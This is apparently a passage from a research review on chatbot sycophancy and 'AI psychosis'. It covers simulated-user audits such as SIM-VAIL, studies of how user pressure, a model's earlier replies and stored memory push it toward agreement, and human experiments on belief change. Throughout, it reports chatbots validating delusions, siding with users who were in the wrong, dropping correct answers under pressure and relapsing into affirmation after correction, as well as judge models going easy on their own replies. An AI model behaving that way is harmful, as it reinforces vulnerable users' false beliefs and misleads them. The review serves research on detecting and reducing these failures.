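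Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, gave the chatbots no persona and based their simulated users on real people's writing. They found 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. The comparison group, matched on activity and language, came from communities on subjects such as cooking and engineering and did not post about mental health. To simulate a user, the researchers gave GPT-5-nano five of a person's posts and told it to reply in that person's style. Each simulated user then talked for 34 turns to GPT-5 or to a small version of Llama or Qwen, two families of open models.

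A classifier gave each turn a *DelusionScore* from 0 to 1, meant to measure how much the text resembles delusion-related language. The table shows the score's average change per turn. For the last column, the chatbot's prompt also contained the DelusionScore of the user's latest message.

| Chatbot | Comparison personas | Personas with delusion-related posts | Same personas, score in the prompt |
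|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.013 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama (8 billion parameters) | −0.014 | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen (8 billion parameters) | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.017 |

The scores moved in the same directions in conversations of 20 and 50 turns, and when the researchers varied how randomly the models chose their words. The sizes of the changes are harder to interpret. With GPT-5, the score averaged 0.75 for personas with delusion-related posts. A steady rise of 0.021 per turn over 34 turns, with that average, would have ended at about 1.10, above the maximum.

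### Does the score detect belief or topic?

To build the classifier, Shimgekar and colleagues took 1,500 posts from the delusion-related communities and 1,500 from the others. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a simple statistical model to tell the two sets apart. The model reached 93% balanced accuracy on posts not used in training. But when two people read 100 posts and judged whether the language was delusion-related, their labels matched the source community only 80% of the time. Even a classifier that always identified the community correctly would differ from these readers' labels on one post in five.

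The communities also include some about depersonalisation (feeling detached or unreal) and excessive daydreaming, neither of which is a delusion. Someone who writes "I used to think strangers were watching me, and I'm glad that's over" might score high because of the subject, even though she no longer holds the belief.

Two of the researchers rated turns from the simulated conversations, and their ratings matched the DelusionScore, grouped into five levels, 76% of the time. So the score tracks something readers can see. But it also rose in conversations about global issues, with keywords such as "warming" and "antarctica", and about stories, characters and books. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the score may partly reflect the topics the source communities prefer.

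The simulated user's instructions suggest another explanation for the main result. GPT-5-nano may settle further into the style of its five sample posts as the conversation goes on. If so, the score would rise for a persona built from posts about paranoia and fall for one built from posts about cooking, even if the chatbot had no influence. This is the pattern in the table. The comparison personas can't rule this out, because they change the user and leave the chatbot the same. Running the same personas with a neutral partner would be a better test.

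The conversations with the score in the prompt come closer to such a test, because the personas were the same and only the chatbot's instructions changed. The trend reversed with all three chatbots, so the replies must have affected what the simulated users wrote. Two human annotators also judged whether delusion-related language had declined in each of 100 conversations, and their answers matched the condition 88% of the time.

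In one example, a simulated user claims that a site's moderators are secretly talking about and targeting her. With the ordinary prompt, the chatbot calls this alarming and asks whether she has noticed other signs that they are watching. When the prompt includes the score, the chatbot says it cannot confirm what the moderators intend and offers to explain how to appeal a moderation decision. The second reply is better, but it changes the subject. If the user starts discussing appeals, her score may fall while her belief stays the same.

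The improvement may not depend on the score's accuracy either. The prompt gave the chatbot a "delusion score" at every turn, and the word "delusion" alone could have made it more careful. Giving some chatbots a constant or random score would test this. If the word alone is enough, a fixed warning might work too, and it would be easier to deploy than a classifier that estimates each user's mental state.

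### An audit of nine chatbots

Developers can train a model on a fixed set of test prompts, which makes good results on those prompts less informative. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes this problem and automated alternatives in which a language model adapts its messages to the chatbot's replies. Anthropic has released two such tools: Petri, which looks for failures, and Bloom, which measures them. Dohnány and colleagues similarly criticize static benchmarks that use short simulated conversations. One benchmark they cite is Au Yeung and colleagues' *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which tests whether language models reinforce delusions and enable harm.

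In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used Petri to build an audit called SIM-VAIL. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", their term for conversations in which replies that would help many people instead reinforce the thinking behind a particular user's condition. For example, reassurance is usually kind, but repeated reassurance can sustain an obsessive-compulsive user's need to keep checking.

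They created 30 personas by combining five vulnerabilities with six aims:

- The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment.
- The aims were to get a belief confirmed, to get reassurance, to rely on the chatbot emotionally, to play down symptoms, to get help with something risky, and to have an extreme state of mind glorified.

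Each persona talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, with instructions to pursue the user's aim and draw out unsafe replies. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation on 13 measures of mental-health risk and quality of support, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each turn.

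The main measure was concerning behaviour, scored from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for personas with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The chatbots gave less concerning replies to a persona with the same six aims but no mental-health vulnerability.

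To check the judge's ratings, the researchers had 27 doctors rate single exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the reply. The doctors' ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49. This is modest, but two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. If doctors' errors are independent, a judge that perfectly matched their shared opinion would correlate with any one doctor at about 0.64, so this judge reached about three-quarters of the possible agreement.

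The phrase "clinically validated" needs some qualification. Of the ten doctors who named a specialty, six were general practitioners, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthesiologist. A psychiatrist on the research team agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did, but he had helped write the personas. Since the doctors saw one exchange at a time, their ratings can't confirm that the judge detects slow drift over a whole conversation.

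**Did using Claude as judge favour Claude?** OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both rated whole conversations. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.91, and neither model was generally lenient towards its own company's chatbots. However, four other judge models each gave lower risk scores to their own replies. The same tendency could have affected the turn-by-turn ratings, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its own replies as well as those of other chatbots.

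As a further check, Weilnhammer and colleagues had GPT-5 play the user and judge Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02 in the main audit. The researchers say this rules out the choice of auditor as the reason for Claude's lead. That is a little too strong, because no other chatbot faced the GPT-5 auditor, so the comparison is between scores from two different tests. But Claude's lead was large, and nothing in these checks suggests that it would disappear.

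### Separating the chatbot's effect from the script

Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with psychosis and mania. Early stopping did not explain the increase, since continuing the shorter conversations to ten turns barely changed the results. The personas might explain some of it. In several of the instructions, included in the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, the user becomes gradually more reliant on the chatbot. The simulated user was also instructed to steer every conversation towards its aim, so its later messages may have been harder to answer safely than its earlier ones.

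An anonymous reviewer made a related objection in the study's *Peer Review File*, that rising risk does not prove a loop, because a chatbot might keep escalating with a user in crisis however that user responded. In reply, the researchers added two experiments. In each of 482 existing conversations, they found the first chatbot reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour. From that point they ran two versions of the conversation, identical except for one message.

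In the first experiment, the chatbot replied again to a calmer version of the user's preceding message. The new replies were much less concerning. The t statistic of 38.3 implies an average improvement of about 1.7 standard deviations of the paired differences. This answers the reviewer's objection about the chatbot, since its behaviour clearly depended on what the user had just written.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning by about 0.4 standard deviations on the same kind of measure, and the benefit was still detectable five turns later. According to the *Peer Review File*, the difference on the ten-point scale was 0.68 points at the first turn after the change and 0.42 at the fifth, a decline that was not statistically significant.

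A calmer reply can improve the chatbot's next reply in two ways. It stays in the chatbot's context and influences the chatbot directly, and it may also calm the user, whose next message then affects the chatbot. Only the second effect is part of the feedback loop between them. In the linear model's example of growth, the direct influence is 0.4, while the influence through the user is only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

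The simulated users pushed their aim slightly less forcefully after the safer reply, but the change was only 0.12 and barely significant (p = 0.027). Much of the lasting improvement may therefore have come from the chatbot's influence on itself. However, the researchers warn that the simulated users' behaviour is hard to interpret because they were instructed to keep pressing. A cleaner test would give the chatbot the same next user message in both versions, so that any remaining difference would have to come from its own earlier reply.

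The practical result holds whichever route matters more. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could run each draft reply through a risk classifier and revise it before the user sees it. Their experiment indicates that catching one bad reply early has benefits beyond that reply, although the conversations remained far from ideal.

### Do simulated users resemble people?

The 27 doctors also rated how realistic the simulated users' messages were. They said 44% read as genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible, and only 1% were clearly artificial. But each message can be plausible even if the set as a whole is unrepresentative. For example, if every simulated user explained her feelings in two well-organised paragraphs, each message might look fine, but few real people write like that every time.

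In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared whole sets of real and simulated conversations. They collected about 1,000 real conversations, on subjects from travel planning to mental health, in which someone worked on one task with a chatbot for at least four turns. They wrote a short description of each task and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Six were ordinary language models with a persona, and the seventh, UserLM, was a model trained on real users' messages.

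Real people wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six persona-based users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The persona-based users also disclosed more about their relationships, past and plans, and gave much more positive feedback. Most made fewer language errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that such users are easier to satisfy than real people and could make chatbots look better than they are. UserLM was closer to real people on most measures, though it wrote only 90 words per conversation.

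More detailed personas made one of these problems worse. Each ordinary model played both a generic "human user" and a character suited to the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes. All three models' disclosures were much less like those of real users when they played the detailed character. Simulations of delusion also rely on detailed personas, so they may have the same problem. A model given a description of its character's symptoms may mention them more readily than a person who has them.

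Liu and colleagues studied practical tasks, so they can't say how these differences affect a simulated belief. The effect could go either way. A simulated user who discloses her symptoms clearly is easier for the chatbot to recognise as ill, but one who praises every reply may encourage it to keep agreeing with her. SIM-VAIL's users differ from real people in the opposite direction, since they are instructed to keep pushing and may resist reassurance that a real person would accept. The same concerns apply when developers use simulated users to train chatbots.

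None of these comparisons shows whether a simulated user changes her mind as a person would. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In the study, 1,035 people discussed everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or benign. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then asked language models to predict how much each person's rating had changed.

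The predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. Predicting how a person will change and simulating that person are different tasks, but both require some sense of how a reply affects a reader. A simulated user also has to get this right at every turn, and an early mistake changes the rest of the conversation.

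Shen and colleagues also tried four existing methods of detecting manipulation in a chatbot's messages. None of the scores correlated with how much people's beliefs changed. SIM-VAIL's judge uses different criteria but also rates the chatbot's messages, so its risk scores may not match how much a reply changes a reader's beliefs.

### Which conclusions survive

Simulations are good for showing that a failure is possible. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in response to a message that a real person might send, the failure is real even if a simulated user wrote the message. Findings about how changing a single message affects a chatbot are also fairly reliable, because both versions of the conversation used the same simulated user.

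Rankings from one fixed simulator are reasonably reliable when the gaps are large, because every chatbot meets the same personas and an overly talkative or persistent user is a problem for all of them. Small gaps are less reliable, because another simulator might expose different weaknesses. A single ranking can also hide large differences between users. In SIM-VAIL, the Grok models were close to the others with obsessive-compulsive personas but far worse with manic ones. The nine chatbots are also older than the leading models of late 2026, so the ranking is weak evidence about what most people use now. SIM-VAIL also tested them without the stored memory and other features of the consumer products.

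SIM-VAIL's results can't be used to estimate how often such conversations occur, because its simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, also warns against using them this way. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor". That is reasonable if it means that at least these kinds of failure exist, but the results don't set a minimum for how often they happen to real users. Anthropic's analysis of real Claude conversations is much better suited to estimating that.

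The simulations also can't show whether a real user's belief would grow or die out. In the linear model's example of a growing belief, a reply's influence on the user is 0.3 and the loop gain is about 1.04. If the influence on a real person were 0.2, with everything else the same, the gain would be about 0.97 and an unwarranted belief would gradually fade. A simulator that set the influence at 0.3 for that person would wrongly show the belief growing without limit.

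## How earlier turns change what the model says

Researchers can study the model's half of the loop without a real or simulated user by editing the text a model reads and comparing its replies. Three parts of that text can push a reply towards a false belief: the view the user states, the model's own earlier replies, and stored facts about the user. In an ordinary conversation, these change together. When a user has argued for a theory over fifty turns, the conversation also contains many replies endorsing it, and the chatbot's memory may describe her as the theory's discoverer. To measure the effect of each part, researchers have to change it while keeping the other two the same.

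### The user's stated view

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the user's view by fixing the first question and the model's answer, storing nothing about the user, and varying only the user's next message. Tran (2026) did this in *Not One Belief*, using factual questions and small open models such as Qwen2.5-7B. The user's second message could ask again, agree, or say the answer was wrong. It could also state the correct answer or a plausible wrong one. This separates the user's stance from the answer the user states.

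Nearly all of the user's influence came from stating an answer. For every full-size model and question set in the main analysis, stating the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did, whether or not the user also said "you are wrong". Stating a wrong answer turned many correct answers into errors. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made some models abandon correct answers but almost never led models to correct an error. A model that ignored users' stated answers would therefore resist their mistakes at the expense of also rejecting their corrections.

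When a user gives an answer to a trivia question, the model can copy it. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B usually did this when they switched to the correct answer. Someone who asks whether her partner despises her gives the model no answer to copy, so her stance may matter more. On a yes-or-no question, the effects of copying and stance can't be separated, because telling the model it is wrong also tells it the other answer.

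In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six older models judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then challenged their verdicts. Asking "Are you sure?" reversed 4% to 11% of the verdicts, and stating the opposite verdict reversed 15.5% to 34%. "Scaffolding" in the title means the extra rounds of feedback and reconsideration that AI agents go through, although the models in this study had no tools and were not carrying out a longer task.

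Jittham's main measure is the share of reviews a model calls genuine. The reported average increase under pressure is 12.8 percentage points, but the paper's table gives about 11.2. When the models instead listed reasons on both sides, with no opinion from the user, the share still rose by about 6 points. Much of the shift may therefore come from reconsidering rather than from agreeing with the user. The size of the harm is also unclear, because average accuracy fell by 6.3 points but the reported reversals imply a fall of about 13.

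### The model's own earlier replies

The cleanest test of self-influence changes a single word. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question and measured its answer to the second. The user's messages were identical in both versions and expressed no view. The effect is

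coupling = log-odds of "yes" after an earlier "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after an earlier "No"

In 21 of the 22 models, the inserted word changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, fewer than half of the question pairs showed positive coupling, where the second answer moves toward the inserted one. Some negative coupling makes sense, since calling chess a sport is a reason not to call it mainly a hobby. But in one model, positive coupling rose from 12% of pairs to 81% when the instructions described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. The questions meant the same in both cases, so the logical relationship between them can't explain the change.

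Self-influence is therefore not the single positive number that the linear model assumes, at least between related questions. Armstrong did not test whether a model that has endorsed a claim will endorse it again.

The experiment also located much of the effect inside the models. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and an earlier "Yes" or "No" shifts them in largely the same direction across topics. Removing this direction from a range of the model's layers left at most 17% of the coupling. But in three models, even the gentler version of this method reversed 22% to 40% of answers to questions asked on their own, so it isn't ready to use as a remedy.

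Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested longer replies in conversations where the user reveals a task piece by piece. They kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On tasks with a right or wrong result, replacing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Across all tasks, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1.

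The benefit did not come from a shorter context, because repeating "Acknowledged" to match the original length worked just as well. Scores rose by 0.22 when the model had to call software functions but fell by 0.13 when it had to write code, perhaps because its earlier drafts were useful.

Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had produced worse results than a single complete request and replaced one reply at a time. Averaged over these conversations, 32% of the replacements improved the final result, 11% worsened it, and the rest didn't change it. Early replies mattered about as much as later ones, so the effect of an early mistake doesn't necessarily fade as the conversation continues. Some of these changes were due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

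These scores measure task performance, not whether a model endorses delusions. But misremembering a requirement and endorsing a delusion can both arise when a model reuses an earlier reply as if it were established fact, which *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) calls "context pollution". The paper also reports that 36.4% of turns in real multi-turn conversations are largely self-contained, so a chatbot could often answer without rereading what it said before.

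### Arguments and replies together

In most studies of long conversations, both speakers' words accumulate. Geng and colleagues, whose findings on how reading can shift a model's position were described earlier, also had pairs of models discuss moral dilemmas and safety questions on which they tended to disagree. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and in 72.7% when the other model argued by giving information. Three other models changed position in 24% to 44% of cases.

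Geng and colleagues also examined the models' actions, for example by offering them tools whose use implied a position. GPT-5's and Claude 4 Sonnet's statements shifted early in the conversation, while their actions kept changing as it went on. Testing only a model's stated opinions could therefore miss part of the effect.

A change of position isn't necessarily a mistake, because the other model may have given good reasons. The figures also don't separate the effect of the other model's arguments from the effect of the model's own concessions. An experimenter could use Li and colleagues' method to separate them, by replaying the other model's messages with the model's own replies blanked out and then asking the model for its position. If most of the shift remained, the other model's arguments would be responsible for it.

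### Stored facts about the user

An experimenter can isolate the effect of memory by opening a new conversation, asking a fixed question that gives no opinion, and changing only the stored information. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong.

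Models wrote some replies without context, some with access to a student's chat history, and some with a short profile extracted from that history. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
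| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Facts about the user explain only part of this. Unrelated synthetic chats with no personal details raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which could have encouraged agreement whatever the profile contained. Giving the model a stranger's profile with the same instruction would test this. In the two models Jain and colleagues checked, how well the model understood a student's personality did not significantly affect how often it sided with the student.

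Students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each model's explanation of a political issue matched their own views. Having the chat history made no significant difference by itself, but the match was closer when the model could infer the student's politics. Each one-point improvement in the accuracy of that inference, as rated by the student, added 0.20 points to the match rating for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Memory can therefore make a model more agreeable in general, or help it infer which view to agree with. Jain and colleagues had to build their own profiles, so commercial memory features may behave differently.

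### After a bad reply

*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes small experiments with simulated users who made delusional claims. The models affirmed these claims in conversation but correctly criticised them when they were presented in isolation. Luthra then tried to correct the models partway through, for example by telling them to be honest or asking them to assess the conversation so far. The models explicitly pushed back after each intervention, but drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the original theme.

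Luthra suggests that the models were following their own earlier validation, which a brief correction could not outweigh, but says the experiments did not test this. The samples were small, and most of the interventions used a single model, a version of Claude Haiku. The comparison with isolated claims removes both the user's persistence and the model's earlier replies, so either could explain the relapse. To separate them, an experimenter could keep the user's messages and the correction but blank out the validating replies. If the model still relapsed, the user's persistence would be the more likely cause.

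Not every model continues the bad behaviour in its conversation history. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same conversation. In it, a researcher played a user who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, and GPT-5 Instant encouraged him. Each model answered 12 test messages with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116 turns. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as validating or adding to the delusion.

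The average risk score for the original 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had low risk scores throughout, and their replies became more protective with more history. Both models often took responsibility for missteps in earlier replies, although another model had written those replies, and used the established relationship to urge the user to seek help.

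This is good evidence that a model can recover from a long run of bad replies, but weak evidence about whether the recovery lasts, because each test ended after one reply and the researchers usually generated that reply only once. Luthra's models also pushed back at first.

### Is consistency a fault?

The question "Are you sure?" gives a model no new evidence to justify abandoning a correct answer. Consistency with earlier turns protects against this kind of pressure, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) build it into the system they describe in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. When the system writes a later reply, it combines the scores that candidate words received in the first turn with their current scores, adjusting both by a trained estimate of whether the answer is correct. This improved accuracy when users tried to persuade the model of something false.

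The model's ordinary confidence would not have reliably shown when it should keep its answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1, the model became more confident after some attempts at persuasion, and in 23.7% of those cases it had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Anchoring to the first reply can also fail, because that reply may itself be sycophantic if the user's first message already contains the false belief.

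In the linear model, the language model's consistency with its earlier turns can weaken or strengthen the feedback loop. In the damped loop, where the user-to-model influence is 0.3, raising the model's self-influence from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the loop gain from 0.96 to about 1.02, and the unwarranted belief starts to grow. But if the same consistency also makes the model harder to move, reducing the user's influence to 0.2, the gain falls back to about 0.96. So consistency helps if it keeps the model close to what it would have said before the pressure began, but does harm if it preserves an endorsement that the pressure produced.

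### Measuring recovery

To test whether a model recovers from its earlier bad replies, an experimenter must create two versions of a conversation with identical user messages, one with bad replies and one with sound ones. The experimenter then continues both with the same new user messages and scores how strongly each new reply endorses the false claim. The difference in scores between the two versions is the lasting effect of the bad replies. SIM-VAIL's replaced-reply experiment did not hold the user's later messages fixed.

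If self-influence is 0.4, the linear model predicts that 16% of the gap will remain after two turns; if it is 0.8, 64% will remain. Real gaps may not shrink so regularly, since Li and colleagues found that early replies could matter as much as recent ones. The test should therefore run for many turns, with the user returning to the claim after the model has corrected it, and it should be repeated. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which some models alternated unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so a single reply could make recovery look either complete or absent.

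The experimenter also needs to know how the model answers with no conversation history. Tran examined 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly both at first and when asked again. Starting a fresh chat fixed none of them, while stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. These errors came from the model's knowledge, so if they persisted in a long conversation, that would not show that the model's earlier replies were the cause.

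Scoring endorsement alone would not show whether the model tells the user that its earlier replies were wrong. If it changes its position without saying so, the user may still count those replies as evidence. The test should also include conversations in which the earlier replies were right and the user objects without giving a reason. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by retracting everything it had said.

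## Experiments on how model replies change people's beliefs

Researchers can measure how a chatbot's replies change users' beliefs by randomly assigning people to chatbots that behave differently, then comparing what they believe afterwards. In the linear model, this estimates the language model's influence on the user. The loop gain also depends on the user's influence on the language model, so an experiment that fixes the replies, or which side the chatbot takes, cannot measure it.

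### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a chatbot that responds to a user's hypothesis with examples. The user has seen some data and has a credence in each of several hypotheses. She tells the chatbot one of them, chosen with a probability equal to her credence in it. An unbiased chatbot ignores her choice and takes its next example from the real world, while a sycophantic chatbot produces an example that would be typical if her hypothesis were true. Either way, she assumes the example is a fair sample of the world and updates by Bayes' rule.

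With the unbiased chatbot, she converges on the hypothesis that best predicts the real data. With the sycophantic one, her credence in each hypothesis *h* stays the same on average:

average of P(h | old data, new example) = P(h | old data)

This happens because the chatbot's examples turn up exactly as often as she expects. Suppose she is 60% confident in A and 40% in B, and each example has a 0.6 chance of favouring whichever is true. She names A 60% of the time, and the example then favours A with probability 0.6. She names B the other 40% of the time, and the example then favours A with probability 0.4. Overall, 52% of the examples favour A and raise her credence in A to 69%, while 48% favour B and lower it to 50%. Her average credence in A is still 60%, whether or not A is true.

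But her credence moves away from 60%. If the first few facts happen to favour A, she names A more often and gets more facts that favour it. Over a long conversation she becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, though she is no more likely to be right than at the start. The chance that she settles on A is 60%, the same as her initial credence.

The loop in this model is complete, since each change in her belief affects what she says next and therefore what she is shown. But the martingale test would not detect it, because nobody can predict the direction of her next update. A population of such users would have a Martingale Score of about zero while all of them became overconfident. The sycophantic bot in Chandra and colleagues' model is easier to detect because it pushes the user's belief in a predictable direction.

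### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a puzzle that psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants had to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but 2-4-6 also fits narrower rules, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants saw a set, stated their best guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sets, and the researchers varied its instructions.

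| Condition | How the chatbot chose triples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Sequence | From a preset list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Rule Disconfirming | To fit the true rule but break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | Freely, with instructions to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% | Shown only in a chart |
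| Rule Confirming | To fit both the true rule and the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT | Freely, with no instructions on choosing triples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

If a participant guessed "increases by 2", for example, the confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and the disconfirming one 2-8-14. The difference in how often these two groups discovered the rule could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in confidence is much too large for that. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones.

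The default and confirming chatbots had similarly low discovery rates. Batista and Griffiths call these rates statistically equivalent, but they counted any difference of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, so even a rate three times the default's 5.9% would have fallen within that margin. The evidence for a difference between the default chatbot and random triples is much stronger.

Random triples also worked better than triples chosen to contradict the guess, probably because a random triple tends to break several wrong rules at once. A contradicting triple such as 2-8-14 breaks "increases by 2" but still suggests a rule about rising, evenly spaced numbers. In the random condition, 16.1% of people dropped out without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. But average confidence in the random condition would have fallen even if everyone who dropped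 out had become more confident.

In the confirming and disconfirming conditions, a change in a participant's belief could alter the next triple. The random condition prevented this, but it also changed what kind of triples people saw, so comparing it with the others doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. A better control would show each participant the confirming triples chosen for somebody else. If most people start by guessing "increases by 2", these would often be the same triples they would have seen anyway, and would probably mislead them just as much. The harm would then come mostly from unrepresentative examples rather than from feedback. Two replies are also too few for feedback to build up.

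### Facts or flattery?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, a second with one instructed to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

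According to Tech Policy Press, the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. Results from one kind of task may therefore not apply to another, since a default chatbot can mislead people about a number rule without making their attitudes to gun control more extreme.

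The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three companies' models, tried to separate the effects of one-sided facts and validation. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up with more extreme attitudes after talking to the sycophantic one than after talking to the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no difference. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended mainly on validation.

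This suggests that making a chatbot less flattering would do little to protect users' beliefs if it still mentioned only the facts on their side. But the study compared two chatbots that pushed in opposite directions, so part of the gap may come from the disagreeable chatbot's facts moderating people's views. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment under way at MIT that also varies the two components separately, but for economic decisions with an objective answer.

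Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Chandra and colleagues' naive user also mistakes a sycophantic chatbot for an unbiased one.

The chatbots answered live, so a participant whose attitude hardened could get replies that validated the hardened attitude. But the researchers measured attitudes only before and after the conversation, and no group received replies written for someone else. The results therefore measure the effect of a sycophantic conversation as a whole. They also concern attitudes more than factual beliefs. Evidence cannot establish a correct level of support for gun control, so a more extreme attitude is not necessarily a sign of amplification.

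### Who was in the right?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied conflicts between people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. In every case, the forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

In two experiments with 1,605 people in total, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants rated how much they were in the right on a seven-point scale.

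Participants who received endorsement gave ratings about 2.0 and 1.5 points higher in the imagined conflicts, and 1.0 point higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.5 points in the real conflicts. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Making the reply's tone warmer, or telling participants that a human had written it, did not significantly change their judgements of who was right.

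These experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The gap that Cheng and colleagues found therefore combines any effect of endorsement with any effect of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic with neutral replies in a 1,099-person study of conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This makes it more likely that criticism accounts for a good part of the gap, although blaming the other person is a different measure from feeling in the right.

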